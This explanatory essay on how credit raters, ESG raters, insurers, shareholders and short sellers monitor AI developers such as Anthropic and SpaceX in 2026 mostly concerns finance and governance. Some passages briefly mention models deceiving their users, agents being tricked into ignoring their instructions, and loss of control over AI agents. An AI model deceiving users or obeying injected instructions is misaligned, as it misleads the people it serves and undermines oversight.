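Fitch was a minor competitor to S&P and Moody's until the late 1990s. In the median industry, it issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, sea, road and pipeline transport. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test how competition affects the older agencies.

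Where Fitch grew most, S&P and Moody's gave higher grades, and those grades matched bond prices and predicted default less well. In one calculation using S&P's grades, junk-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects less future business has less to lose by giving a current client too high a grade.

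Fitch chose where to expand, so this was not a clean natural experiment. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth in an industry was unrelated to that industry's profits or borrowing, and they got similar results using growth predicted from its 1995 market share. But *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of grades after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. That casts doubt on the claim about inflated grades but doesn't directly address the claim about predicting default, which matters more to anyone who relies on the grades.

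The arrival of Egan-Jones, a small agency whose clients are investors, had the opposite effect. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's grades before and after Egan-Jones began to cover each company. The study covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to the CFA Institute's digest (2014). Xia calculated each company's probability of default with a standard model based on its share price and debts, then checked how closely S&P's grades followed that probability. After Egan-Jones arrived, the grades were three times as responsive to credit risk. Share prices also fell further when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that its downgrades contained more new information.

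S&P seems to have changed its behaviour only where Egan-Jones gave a lower grade. Only a lower public grade could embarrass S&P if the company later failed. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, so some of the improvement could have another cause, but that choice alone would not obviously explain a response only to lower grades.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* (Li, 2025) found that managers volunteered more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their companies, particularly when they had strong reasons to hide it. Coverage by S&P was not associated with a similar increase.

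Raters paid by investors can also be biased. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which suits investors who want more income without breaking rules about risk. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that people rating a company tended to give ratings that suited their clients' existing investments. In *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones.

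The benefit therefore came more from S&P having to consider a critic that the rated company did not pay than from Egan-Jones being right. A new rater tends to improve scrutiny when it can publish a worse grade without losing the company's business and investors notice the disagreement, but it may weaken scrutiny when it competes for the same company's fees. An Indian experiment that changed who paid pollution auditors also found that the payer matters.

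### Anthropic's junk rating

In June 2026 the Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), which is much smaller than the big three agencies, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. The public learned of the rating only months later, when the *Financial Times* obtained documents about a $35 billion deal to finance chips. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) summarises the documents. The chipmaker Broadcom had guaranteed most of the debt, and KBRA's grade mattered for the remaining $4.4 billion or so, where investors depended on Anthropic itself.

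Anthropic gave KBRA its revenue, adjusted operating income and forecasts for the second quarter. It did not provide free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) or a standard measure of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. The analysts estimated some of the missing figures and used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model. They also lacked the detailed terms of up to $42 billion of notes that Anthropic might issue to pay for leasing chips. The published account does not indicate that KBRA asked for safety test results.

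The episode also shows how little the public may learn from a private rating. Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX lines up blue chip credit ratings* (2026) notes that companies sometimes obtain private grades, or informal feedback that doesn't count as a rating. Investors in the chip deal could use KBRA's opinion, but until the leak nobody else could compare it with other evidence. Even basic figures were uncertain. 许 reported that Anthropic had no debt on its own balance sheet at the end of June, but the prospectus showed $6.2 billion of notes owed to Amazon.

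KBRA, like the big three, earns most of its fees from borrowers. Yet it gave Anthropic a junk grade, so being paid by borrowers did not guarantee a flattering result. Anthropic's bankers wanted a higher rating from the larger agencies. In September, GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* said Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were reportedly lobbying for investment-grade ratings for Anthropic and OpenAI once the companies listed. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) explained that the banks wanted access to the huge corporate bond market.

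A better credit grade would lower Anthropic's interest payments. 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*, describes a $15 billion credit line on which Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate with an A grade and 1.25 points above it with BBB−. The difference would be $75 million a year if Anthropic borrowed the full amount. That is small for a company whose revenue was $33 billion in nine months, but the grade could affect the cost of later borrowing much more. Bankers were already planning another chip deal with $18 billion of debt that would depend on Anthropic's own credit. Each percentage point of interest on that debt would cost $180 million a year.

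The lenders will also give up certain guarantees and claims on collateral if at least two of the big three agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, so one strict agency can't block the benefit. A leading bond index adopted a similar rule in 2005, when it began to use the middle of the three agencies' grades instead of the lower of S&P's and Moody's. After that, it took two junk grades instead of one to put a bond in the junk category.

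As of 23 November, none of the three agencies had published a rating of Anthropic. Managers of large bond funds expected a grade in the BB range, in line with KBRA's. They worried most about the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, although only $70.7 billion of it falls due in the year after September 2026 and some contracts allow Anthropic to withdraw. The three agencies now have audited accounts that KBRA lacked. An investor-paid agency such as Egan-Jones, which works from public information, could also use these accounts, and its opinion might do more to keep the other agencies strict.

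### SpaceX's rockets, satellites and AI

SpaceX fared much better, with all three large agencies giving it an investment-grade rating on 18 June, six days after its shares began trading. Mealha (2026), in *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high*, reports that the agencies based their confidence mainly on its rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet business. capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* adds that Moody's used its method for telecommunications companies because Starlink brings in most of the revenue and earnings.

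The rating agencies treated AI largely as an expensive building project. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceXs quickfire investment brings skeptics* (2026) reports that S&P expected SpaceX to spend more cash than it earned until 2030 and its adjusted debt to reach $132 billion in 2028. Fitch expected the company to postpone optional spending if money ran short. SpaceX also promised to hold at least $25 billion in cash, which the agencies counted in its favour.

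A serious fault in one of xAI's models would barely affect that reasoning unless it also damaged Starlink or led to a huge fine. The fault might even reduce SpaceX's need for cash if the company responded by building fewer data centres. Moody's did expect some growth from AI, citing $75 billion in contracts to supply computing power to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX's credit therefore depends partly on Anthropic's ability to pay, and a safety failure at Anthropic could matter more to SpaceX's lenders than one at xAI.

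The agencies have been willing to lower ratings over excessive spending on AI. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* describes S&P's July 2026 downgrade of Oracle, which rents data centres to AI developers. S&P lowered the company's rating from BBB to BBB−, the last step above junk, having given a first warning a year earlier.

| Borrower | Agency and grade | Date | Main concern reported | Source |
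|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Moody's, Baa1 | 18 June 2026 | Cost of AI, delays to its Starship rocket, Elon Musk's control | Mealha |
| SpaceX | Fitch, BBB+ | 18 June 2026 | Access to capital while spending exceeds income | capefearadvisors |
| SpaceX | S&P, BBB | 18 June 2026 | Young AI business, need for capital | Mealha |
| Anthropic | KBRA, BB+ | June 2026 | None reported | 许 |
| Oracle | S&P, cut to BBB− | July 2026 | Heavy spending before AI contracts pay off | PPC Land |

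### How an AI accident could change a grade

The rating agencies have published little about the risk of AI accidents or forced withdrawals of models. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) lists the main things the agency is monitoring, all of them financial: whether AI investments make money, whether demand lasts, whether companies build too much, and how to treat commitments that resemble debt. Press accounts of the SpaceX ratings also mention no risk of an accident involving an AI model. Moody's came closest to a safety concern when it warned that Musk's voting power limits independent oversight by the board.

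The agencies' general methods do allow them to consider safety. S&P assesses a company's business and finances separately, combines the two, and adjusts the result for matters such as liquidity and governance. If a government ordered a developer to withdraw its best model, S&P could lower its assessment of the business because customers might leave, and of the finances because income would fall. A cover-up could also lower its assessment of governance. Moody's and Fitch also consider social risks, including how a company treats its customers, but only insofar as they affect its credit.

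Earlier product failures suggest the agencies would react to the cost of an accident more than to the accident itself. Regulators around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. Moody's lowered Boeing's grade from A2 to A3 that December, two days after the company said it would suspend production of the aircraft. Equifax, a company that keeps credit records, revealed in September 2017 that hackers had stolen the data of more than 140 million people. Moody's changed its outlook on Equifax to negative in May 2019, after the company set aside $690 million for the consequences.

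For an AI developer, a government order could therefore matter more than the danger that prompted it. The order would immediately affect sales, especially at Anthropic, which has no rocket or advertising business to fall back on. A model's tendency to deceive its users would have no such effect as long as customers stayed and nobody sued.

### Sustainability ratings

Sustainability ratings, or ESG ratings, cover environmental, social and governance matters and sound closer to safety than credit ratings do. But the raters disagree widely about what to measure and how. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between credit ratings from different agencies was 0.92. The paper attributed 56% of the disagreement to measuring the same thing differently,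 38% to covering different things and only 6% to giving them different weights. So two raters may both score a company on "product safety" and reach different conclusions.

Eco-Business' *SpaceX’s rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores* reports that the index company MSCI gave SpaceX its lowest grade, CCC, the day before trading began. A week later the credit agencies gave it investment grades. The opinions are compatible because MSCI was judging how SpaceX managed its risks compared with others in its industry, not whether it would repay its debts. Asia Business Daily's *SpaceX Receives Lowest 'CCC' ESG Rating from MSCI Ahead of IPO* reports that MSCI's main concerns included Musk's voting power and the board's lack of independence, a weakness Moody's also noticed.

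MSCI defines the risks it rates as those that may bring a company financial losses or benefits. Like the materiality test in securities law, this definition leaves out harm to other people unless the company may have to pay for it. For software and internet companies, MSCI has mainly looked at issues such as data privacy, staff, governance and carbon emissions. It also scores public controversies, and National Technology News' *SpaceX handed ‘same ESG rating as Russia after Ukraine invasion’* reports that SpaceX got one out of ten. An AI incident could lower such a score, but usually only after a journalist, court or regulator has made it public.

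### What insurers exclude and what they test

Insurers have a more direct reason to care about accidents, because a liability policy pays for harm to other people. Many have tried to avoid the risk from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest lets an insurer refuse to pay for injury, property damage or defamation arising from these systems. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

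Insurers worry about many customers claiming at once. If one restaurant burns down, the premiums from thousands of others cover the claim. If thousands of companies use the same model and an update makes it give harmful advice, they could all claim in the same week. The cost of insuring the developer is also hard to estimate because there are few past claims. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Anthropic had just agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure, to settle a copyright case.

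Some insurers sell cover for AI, and they ask for technical evidence that credit raters rarely request. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and uses test data to estimate how often a system will make errors. Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a system before insuring it and offers policies that pay out if its performance later falls too far. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started in 2025, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents, and repeatedly tests agents for problems such as leaking data or being tricked into ignoring their instructions. Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI or sell products built on it, so the tests concern a particular product and would probably miss a dangerous ability that the product doesn't use.

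Insurance can make companies safer under the right conditions. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, where a state fund had paid to clean up leaks without charging more for riskier tanks. After the fund closed, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks. Leaks became more than 20% less frequent compared with states that kept their funds. The law required owners to have cover, and insurers could check a tank's age and learn from decades of leaks. An AI developer can go without cover for most kinds of harm, and nobody has comparable records of accidents.

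Listed developers also buy insurance that helps pay for shareholder lawsuits against their directors and senior managers. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in this business for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010) and found that insurers did little to monitor companies after selling them a policy. These insurers may ask whether an AI developer has described its risks honestly, but they have little reason to test its models.

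### How to tell whether a rating contains safety information

The grade alone doesn't show whether safety affected it, because it combines everything the agency considered. A reader can start with the passage in the accompanying explanation on what could lead to a downgrade. If that passage mentions only debt, cash flow and market share, safety probably had no separate effect on the grade. A more informative explanation would name an event, such as a ban on a model, and estimate the lost revenue. Fitch has also published scores from 1 to 5 for how relevant social and governance issues are to a company's credit, where 4 or 5 means that the issue affected the grade.

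How far a rating can be trusted also depends on what evidence the agency had. Private access helps only if it covers the problem in question. An agency can study a developer's confidential forecasts for weeks without seeing a single test of its models. An explanation that cites an outside evaluator's results, or describes what the agency asked the developer's safety staff, deserves more weight than one that repeats the developer's published commitments. Readers can also check whether the developer paid for the grade and whether an agency it did not pay has given a lower one.

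An insurance policy's price and exclusions reveal more than its existence. A developer can truthfully say it has insurance even if the policy excludes most of the harm its models could do. The best evidence would be an insurer raising a premium, lowering the limit or withdrawing cover because a model failed a test. Insurers usually keep such decisions confidential, so a reader may have to ask the developer which tests its insurer required, what harms the policy excludes and how much the policy would pay for a single accident.

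## What large shareholders and short sellers look for

Shareholders acting together can normally replace a company's directors, which rating agencies and insurers can't do. Short sellers can't either, but they make money when bad news comes out. Both shareholders and short sellers care about a safety problem mainly for its effect on the share price. An index fund may hold a share for decades, while a short seller often has to be right within a year or two.

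### What a large shareholder can do

An investor with a large stake can question managers in private, vote, submit a proposal for a shareholder vote, or sell. Since 2000, SEC rules have barred managers from giving an investor material information that the public lacks, unless the investor agrees to keep it confidential. A fund that asks about a dangerous model will therefore hear mostly explanations of what the company has already published. Most shareholder proposals are only requests, which the board can refuse even if a majority supports them.

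An index fund holds every company on a list, such as the S&P 500, roughly in proportion to each company's value, so it can't sell its shares in a company because it dislikes how the managers behave. *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (Appel, Gormley and Keim, 2016) sets out arguments that this could weaken or strengthen the fund's oversight of managers. The fund has little reason to study any one company, because it only has to match the index, and managers needn't fear that it will sell. But an owner that can't sell may try harder to improve the company, and index funds have a lot of votes.

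An index fund also owns many of the companies that an AI accident might hurt, so in principle index investors have a broader interest in safety than other financial monitors do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a flaw in a developer's model would cost other listed companies $18 billion, and that one fund manager's clients own 8% of each of them. Preventing the accident would save those clients $1.44 billion. But at a fee of 0.05% a year, the fund manager would earn only $720,000 a year on that amount, which might pay for one experienced AI researcher.

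Index managers employ few people to watch companies. Lucian Bebchuk and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the three largest had an average of about 21 each, for holdings in thousands of companies. Index managers have also become more cautious in private meetings with companies. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that large investors who press a company's management to change course may have to file the longer disclosures required of activists, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings.

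### The border between the Russell 1000 and 2000

Institutional investors, like analysts, choose their companies, so researchers looked for cases where a company's ownership changed by chance. They thought the Russell indexes provided some. Until 2006, Russell ranked American companies by market value at the end of each May and put the largest 1,000 in one index and the next 2,000 in another.

A company's weight in an index is roughly its value divided by the total value of the index. Suppose the companies in the Russell 1000 are worth $15 trillion and those in the Russell 2000 are worth $1.5 trillion (again, invented numbers). A Russell 1000 fund puts $133 of every million dollars into a company worth $2 billion, while a Russell 2000 fund puts in $1,333. A company that slips from 1,000th place to 1,001st should therefore attract index funds even though it has hardly changed.

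Boone and White (2015), in *The effect of institutional ownership on firm transparency and information production*, found that companies just inside the Russell 2000 had more institutional investors than companies just too large for it. Managers at the companies inside the index also disclosed more, more analysts followed these companies, and their shares were easier to trade. Bird and Karolyi (2016), in *Do Institutional Investors Demand Public Disclosure?*, found that these companies' reports of important events were 4.7% longer and contained 21.3% more graphics.

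Appel and colleagues looked only at passive funds, which track an index or a style of investing instead of picking shares. These funds owned about 66% more of the companies at the top of the Russell 2000 than of those at the bottom of the Russell 1000. The table gives the estimated effect of raising passive funds' ownership by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Share of directors who are independent of management | Up 0.7 standard deviations |
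| Chance of removing a poison pill (a defence against takeovers) | Up 3.5 percentage points, when 4% of companies remove one in a normal year |
| Chance of making it easier for shareholders to call a special meeting | Up 2.5 points, when 0.6% do so in a normal year |
| Unequal voting rights | Down about 1 standard deviation |
| Support for managers' own proposals | Down 0.75 standard deviations |
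| Chance of a campaign by an activist hedge fund | Down 1.6 points |

Passive funds showed little sign of affecting executives' pay or what companies invested in. They apparently pressed for a few standard policies that were easy to check and left most other decisions to managers. If they treat AI developers the same way, they will ask whether the directors are independent but not how the company tests its models.

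### A flaw in the Russell experiment

Most of these studies located the border between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000 in a way that made the comparison unreliable. Russell doesn't give researchers its May ranking, so they worked backwards from the index weights it published in June. Those weights count only the shares that outsiders can trade, so a company whose founders hold most of the stock ranks lower in its index. As a result, researchers were largely comparing companies with high insider ownership, at the bottom of the Russell 1000, with companies with low insider ownership, at the top of the Russell 2000.

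Wei and Young (*Selection Bias or Treatment Effect?*, 2024) reproduced the jump in institutional ownership that Boone and White found, then showed that almost the same gap had existed in March, before Russell revised the lists. Between March and September, ownership changed by about the same amount on both sides of the border. Companies just above and just below the border also differed in size by an average of $726 million, when they should have been nearly equal. When Wei and Young reconstructed the May ranking from public data, the jump in total institutional ownership disappeared.

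Appel and colleagues had avoided the worst of this problem by adjusting for market value in May, and they claimed an effect only on passive funds. They also objected to the test using March ownership, because a company often stays in the same index from year to year and its ownership in March could reflect Russell's earlier decisions. That could explain the gap in ownership but not the gap in size. Wei and Young then examined whether adjusting for an imperfect measure of size is enough.

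The findings on governance are more reliable than those on disclosure, though both are uncertain. The estimated effect on unequal voting rights is suspiciously large, since founders rarely give up such rights. There is also evidence that index funds vote against managers less often than active funds do on contentious questions. All of this evidence concerns companies ranked around 1,000th by size in the United States, while Anthropic is one of the largest.

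### Distracted shareholders

Even shareholders with votes and good intentions can be too busy to watch a company. In *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions* (2017), Elisabeth Kempf, Alberto Manconi and Oliver Spalt looked for times when a company's large investors had urgent business elsewhere. If a fund has half its money in banks and also owns part of a drug company, a banking crisis will probably take up its managers' time, even though nothing has happened at the drug company. The measure of distraction was highest for companies whose main investors had large holdings in another industry with extreme gains or losses.

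Companies with distracted shareholders made more value-destroying acquisitions outside their own industry. They were also more likely to time stock option grants to favour their chief executive, and less likely to fire the chief executive for poor results. Because the distraction came from unrelated industries, these findings are fairly good evidence that large shareholders usually restrain managers.

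Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found more workplace injuries at companies with distracted shareholders, especially where governance was weak. These companies spent less on safety, gave employees heavier workloads and manipulated earnings more. Researchers found the same pattern at companies straining to meet analysts' forecasts. Zhang's findings suggest that attentive shareholders can protect people other than themselves. But employers have to pay for many of their employees' injuries, so shareholders have a financial reason to care about them.

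At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic is hard for a fund manager to forget. Distraction is more likely at smaller developers such as Zhipu and MiniMax.

### Anthropic's owners and its voters

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and most of its economic owners do not control shareholder votes. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Seven co-founders jointly hold the only Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve this control.

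The founders therefore win any vote on which most of them agree. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote". But if most of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. The Class F share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

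The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board, currently four of the seven directors. The trustees can back a costly safety decision without losing money, and the directors they choose can see internal records. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), existing trustees appoint new ones, who serve renewable one-year terms. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

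Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it. The trustees' backgrounds support the first point, though trustees with general experience can hire experts. We will learn more about how much the trust matters if the trustees ever disagree with the founders over a model.

Many investors worry when someone's share of the votes exceeds their share of the company. Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly 9% of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figure of about 240 million Class A shares each, but control more than half the general vote. Critics argue that such owners bear only a small part of the losses from their mistakes. Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld reply in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (2026) that a strong controlling owner solves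 a different problem, which is that thousands of small shareholders can't keep a hired manager in check. Technology companies that listed with unequal votes also beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

Good returns don't show whether such control is good for safety. It could help founders resist shareholders who want a model released early, but it could equally help them ignore shareholders who think the model is dangerous. Money still matters to Anthropic's founders, since each one's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, although they have pledged to give 80% away.

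### Suppliers that own part of their customer

After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%, stakes worth about $219 billion and $201 billion at the offer price. Their Class N shares have no vote on general matters. Google added about $10 billion to its stake in a private sale alongside the public offering. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC also bought Class N shares in the private sale.

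These investors have other ways to influence the company. Zinner describes contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw financing from its suppliers and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though there is no evidence that suppliers have used these rights to pressure it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors.

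A cloud company that sells Anthropic's models to its own customers will probably hear about serious faults early, and it has a reason to demand fixes. It also earns money when Anthropic rents more computers, so it gains when training speeds up and loses some business when training pauses. Google also competes with Anthropic, but with $201 billion at stake, it could lose heavily by publicising a failure at Anthropic. All three investors therefore have good access and expertise but mixed reasons to speak, so Anthropic's other shareholders can't rely on them to watch safety.

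### SpaceX and the index funds

Elon Musk has much firmer control of SpaceX than the founders have of Anthropic. investingLive (2026) reports that when SpaceX filed its prospectus, Musk held 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and had 85.1% of all votes. According to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, which means he cannot be dismissed unless he votes for it.

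Gadget Review's *Zero Recourse* reports that SpaceX has also adopted Texas law, under which a shareholder needs $1 million of stock or a 3% stake to submit a proposal. The company's rules limit investor lawsuits too. Sen, Kerber and McGee quote the investor Bruce Herbert, who said this "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously".

Large investors complained before SpaceX's listing. The Council of Institutional Investors warned the company in a letter that buyers of its Class A shares would have little or no voice (CII, 2026). Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance* reported a similar warning from SOC Investment Group. The sale went ahead, and the shares rose on the first day.

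Index funds weaken such protests because they must buy whatever joins the index. Particle.news' *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Musk Retains Sweeping Control, Curtails Shareholder Rights* noted that rules for adding large newcomers quickly could bring passive money into SpaceX soon after its listing. Avantis Investors (2026) cites a forecast that index funds would trade about $350 billion of shares on 26 June, when Russell revised its lists. A founder who expects index funds to buy anyway has less reason to offer them votes. Appel and colleagues found that passive funds oppose unequal voting rights, but founders have already set the voting rules by the time these funds buy into a newly listed developer.

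### Shareholder votes on AI

Shareholders of older technology companies have already rejected several proposals about AI. In 2023 and 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, including risks to the public. In 2024 the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft to report on how it obtains data to train AI.

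Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, and the founders of Alphabet about 51% of that company's. To see what everyone else thought, divide the support by the share of votes that the founders don't control:

support among other shareholders = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of votes)

This assumes that the founders opposed the proposal and that every other share voted. Some shares never vote, so the true figure is probably higher.

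| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Total support | Support among other shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | AI misinformation | 21% | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | AI misinformation | 17% | At least 43% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | AI misinformation | 18% | At least 36% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Sources of AI training data | 36% | 36% |

Meta had the lowest total, yet its ordinary shareholders were about twice as likely to support the proposal as Microsoft's. They may have trusted Meta less on misinformation, or used the vote to protest Zuckerberg's control.

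None of these proposals covered how a company tests for dangerous abilities or whether its models deceive their users. Misinformation and copyright were familiar problems that investors could connect to lawsuits and damaged reputations. A failed proposal can still be useful, because the board has to publish its reasons for opposing it, and those reasons sometimes describe safety practices for the first time.

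An investor who bought Anthropic shares at the offering could not submit a shareholder proposal before November 2027. Under thresholds the SEC set in 2020, someone who has held shares for only a year needs $25,000 worth to submit one. Companies have also found it easier to exclude proposals. For the year from October 2025, the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding them.

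### How short sellers profit from exposing problems

Short sellers profit when a share's price falls, so some investigate a company, bet against it and then publish what they found. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research accused the truck maker Nikola of filming a truck rolling down a hill so that it seemed to drive under its own power. Nikola admitted that the truck had not been driving itself forward, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud. Like Nikola's video, a faked demonstration of an AI model would be an attractive target because the claim would be specific, former employees would know the truth, and investors would care.

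Dyck and colleagues credited short sellers with exposing 22 of 152 frauds. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (2010), by Jonathan Karpoff and Xiaoxia Lou, examined companies that had misstated their accounts. Short selling began an unusual rise about 19 months before the public found out, and it rose most where the misconduct was worst. Misconduct also became public sooner at companies with more short selling. Short sellers may have helped to expose it, or they may have chosen companies that were about to be caught.

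An SEC trial made it possible to separate those explanations. From 2005 to 2007 the SEC exempted about a third of the companies in the Russell 3000 from rules that restricted short selling while a share's price was falling. It chose them by ranking companies by trading volume and taking every third one, which is close to random. In *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (2016), Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Karpoff found that the exempt companies manipulated their earnings less during the trial and returned to their earlier levels of manipulation when it ended. These companies were also more likely to be caught for frauds that had begun before the trial.

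The result is less certain than a single randomised trial would normally make it, because dozens of other studies have used the same trial to look for effects on everything from innovation to pay. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes and the trial affected none of them, the chance of at least one apparently significant result at the usual 5% level is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Davidson Heath, Matthew Ringgenberg and colleagues made this criticism in *Reusing Natural Experiments* (2023), and found that many published results from the trial no longer looked significant after they allowed for the number of tests. The number of shares sold short barely changed during the trial, so any effect on earnings probably came from managers' fear of short sellers. Fang and colleagues' finding is more convincing than most because the change they found reversed when the trial ended. The number of tests is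 also a reason for caution about studies that use the Russell border, or the brokerage mergers and closures that researchers have used to study accounts, pay, pollution and injuries.

### Problems that take too long to matter

Short sellers' best-known reports on AI companies have been about the companies' finances. In 2023 Grizzly Research accused SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed company that trains large language models, of inflating its revenue, which SenseTime denied. Kerrisdale Capital questioned the accounts of C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. Neither report focused on whether the companies' models were dangerous.

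Short sellers could investigate safety if it paid. Anyone can buy access to most leading models, so a short seller could hire experts to test one without the developer's invitation. The experts wouldn't see unreleased models or internal records, but they might show that a published safety claim was false.

Waiting is expensive, however. A short seller pays a fee to borrow shares and loses money whenever the price rises. Roughly, for each dollar of shares sold short:

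profit ≈ d − (f + g) × t

Here d is the fall in price when the problem comes out, f is the yearly borrowing fee, g is how much the shares rise each year before then, and t is the wait in years. Suppose a revelation would lower the price by 20%, borrowing costs 3% a year and the shares otherwise rise 10% a year. The short seller breaks even if the news takes about 18 months to arrive (0.20 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 1.5 years) and loses money if it takes longer. If the shares rise 30% a year, the break-even wait is about seven months.

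Anthropic's first two weeks on the stock market show how fast a short seller's losses can mount. Someone who sold the shares short at the close on 20 November, for $88.91, would have been down about $21 a share by 1 December, when the stock traded at around $110. They would have had that loss even if they were right about a flaw in one of Anthropic's models.

Short sellers are most useful for finding problems that a company is hiding and that will soon drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit or a ban. They have little reason to look for a tendency that might cause harm in five years, or for harm that customers will tolerate. They also couldn't profit from a catastrophe bad enough to close the stock market, because nobody would be left to pay them.

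### Signs that the owners change nothing

A reader can start by adding up the votes of founders and other insiders. If they hold more than 50%, everyone else's vote on ordinary matters is effectively advisory, and the useful evidence is how the board responds when many of the other shareholders object. If 60% of them ask for a report on safety testing and the company neither publishes one nor explains why not, a larger vote the next year probably won't change anything either. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% doesn't decide who fills the trust's seats on the board, so it also matters whether the trust ever replaces a director after a safety dispute.

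Large investors publish accounts of their meetings with companies, but often report only that they "discussed AI". A stronger sign of influence is when a company adopts a new practice after investors asked for it, such as sending test results directly to a board committee. The timing alone doesn't prove that investors caused the change, because a regulator or a journalist may have asked for the same thing.

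Sales by shareholders are harder to interpret. Large American investment managers must report their holdings after each quarter, so the first broad picture of who owns Anthropic should appear by mid-February 2027. If active funds sell after a safety failure, the company's managers may take notice. Index funds will keep the shares after almost any failure, so their continued ownership isn't evidence that they were satisfied with the company's response.

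Short-selling figures come out twice a month. A sharp rise with no obvious financial explanation is worth investigating, though traders also sell short to offset other bets. A low figure may only mean that the shares are rising too fast for anyone to risk betting against them.

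## What safety evaluators can find and may publish

Safety evaluators test models directly or read the developer's internal records, while shareholders and short sellers mostly hear about a model's behaviour second-hand. Evaluators look for harm to anyone, not only shareholders. But they usually need the developer's permission to access its models and records, and often need its approval for what they publish.

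### Who the evaluators are

METR is an American nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It relies on donations, refuses any from employees of the leading AI companies, and has not taken money from the companies themselves. The companies do give it free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it probably needs developers' cooperation more than their money.

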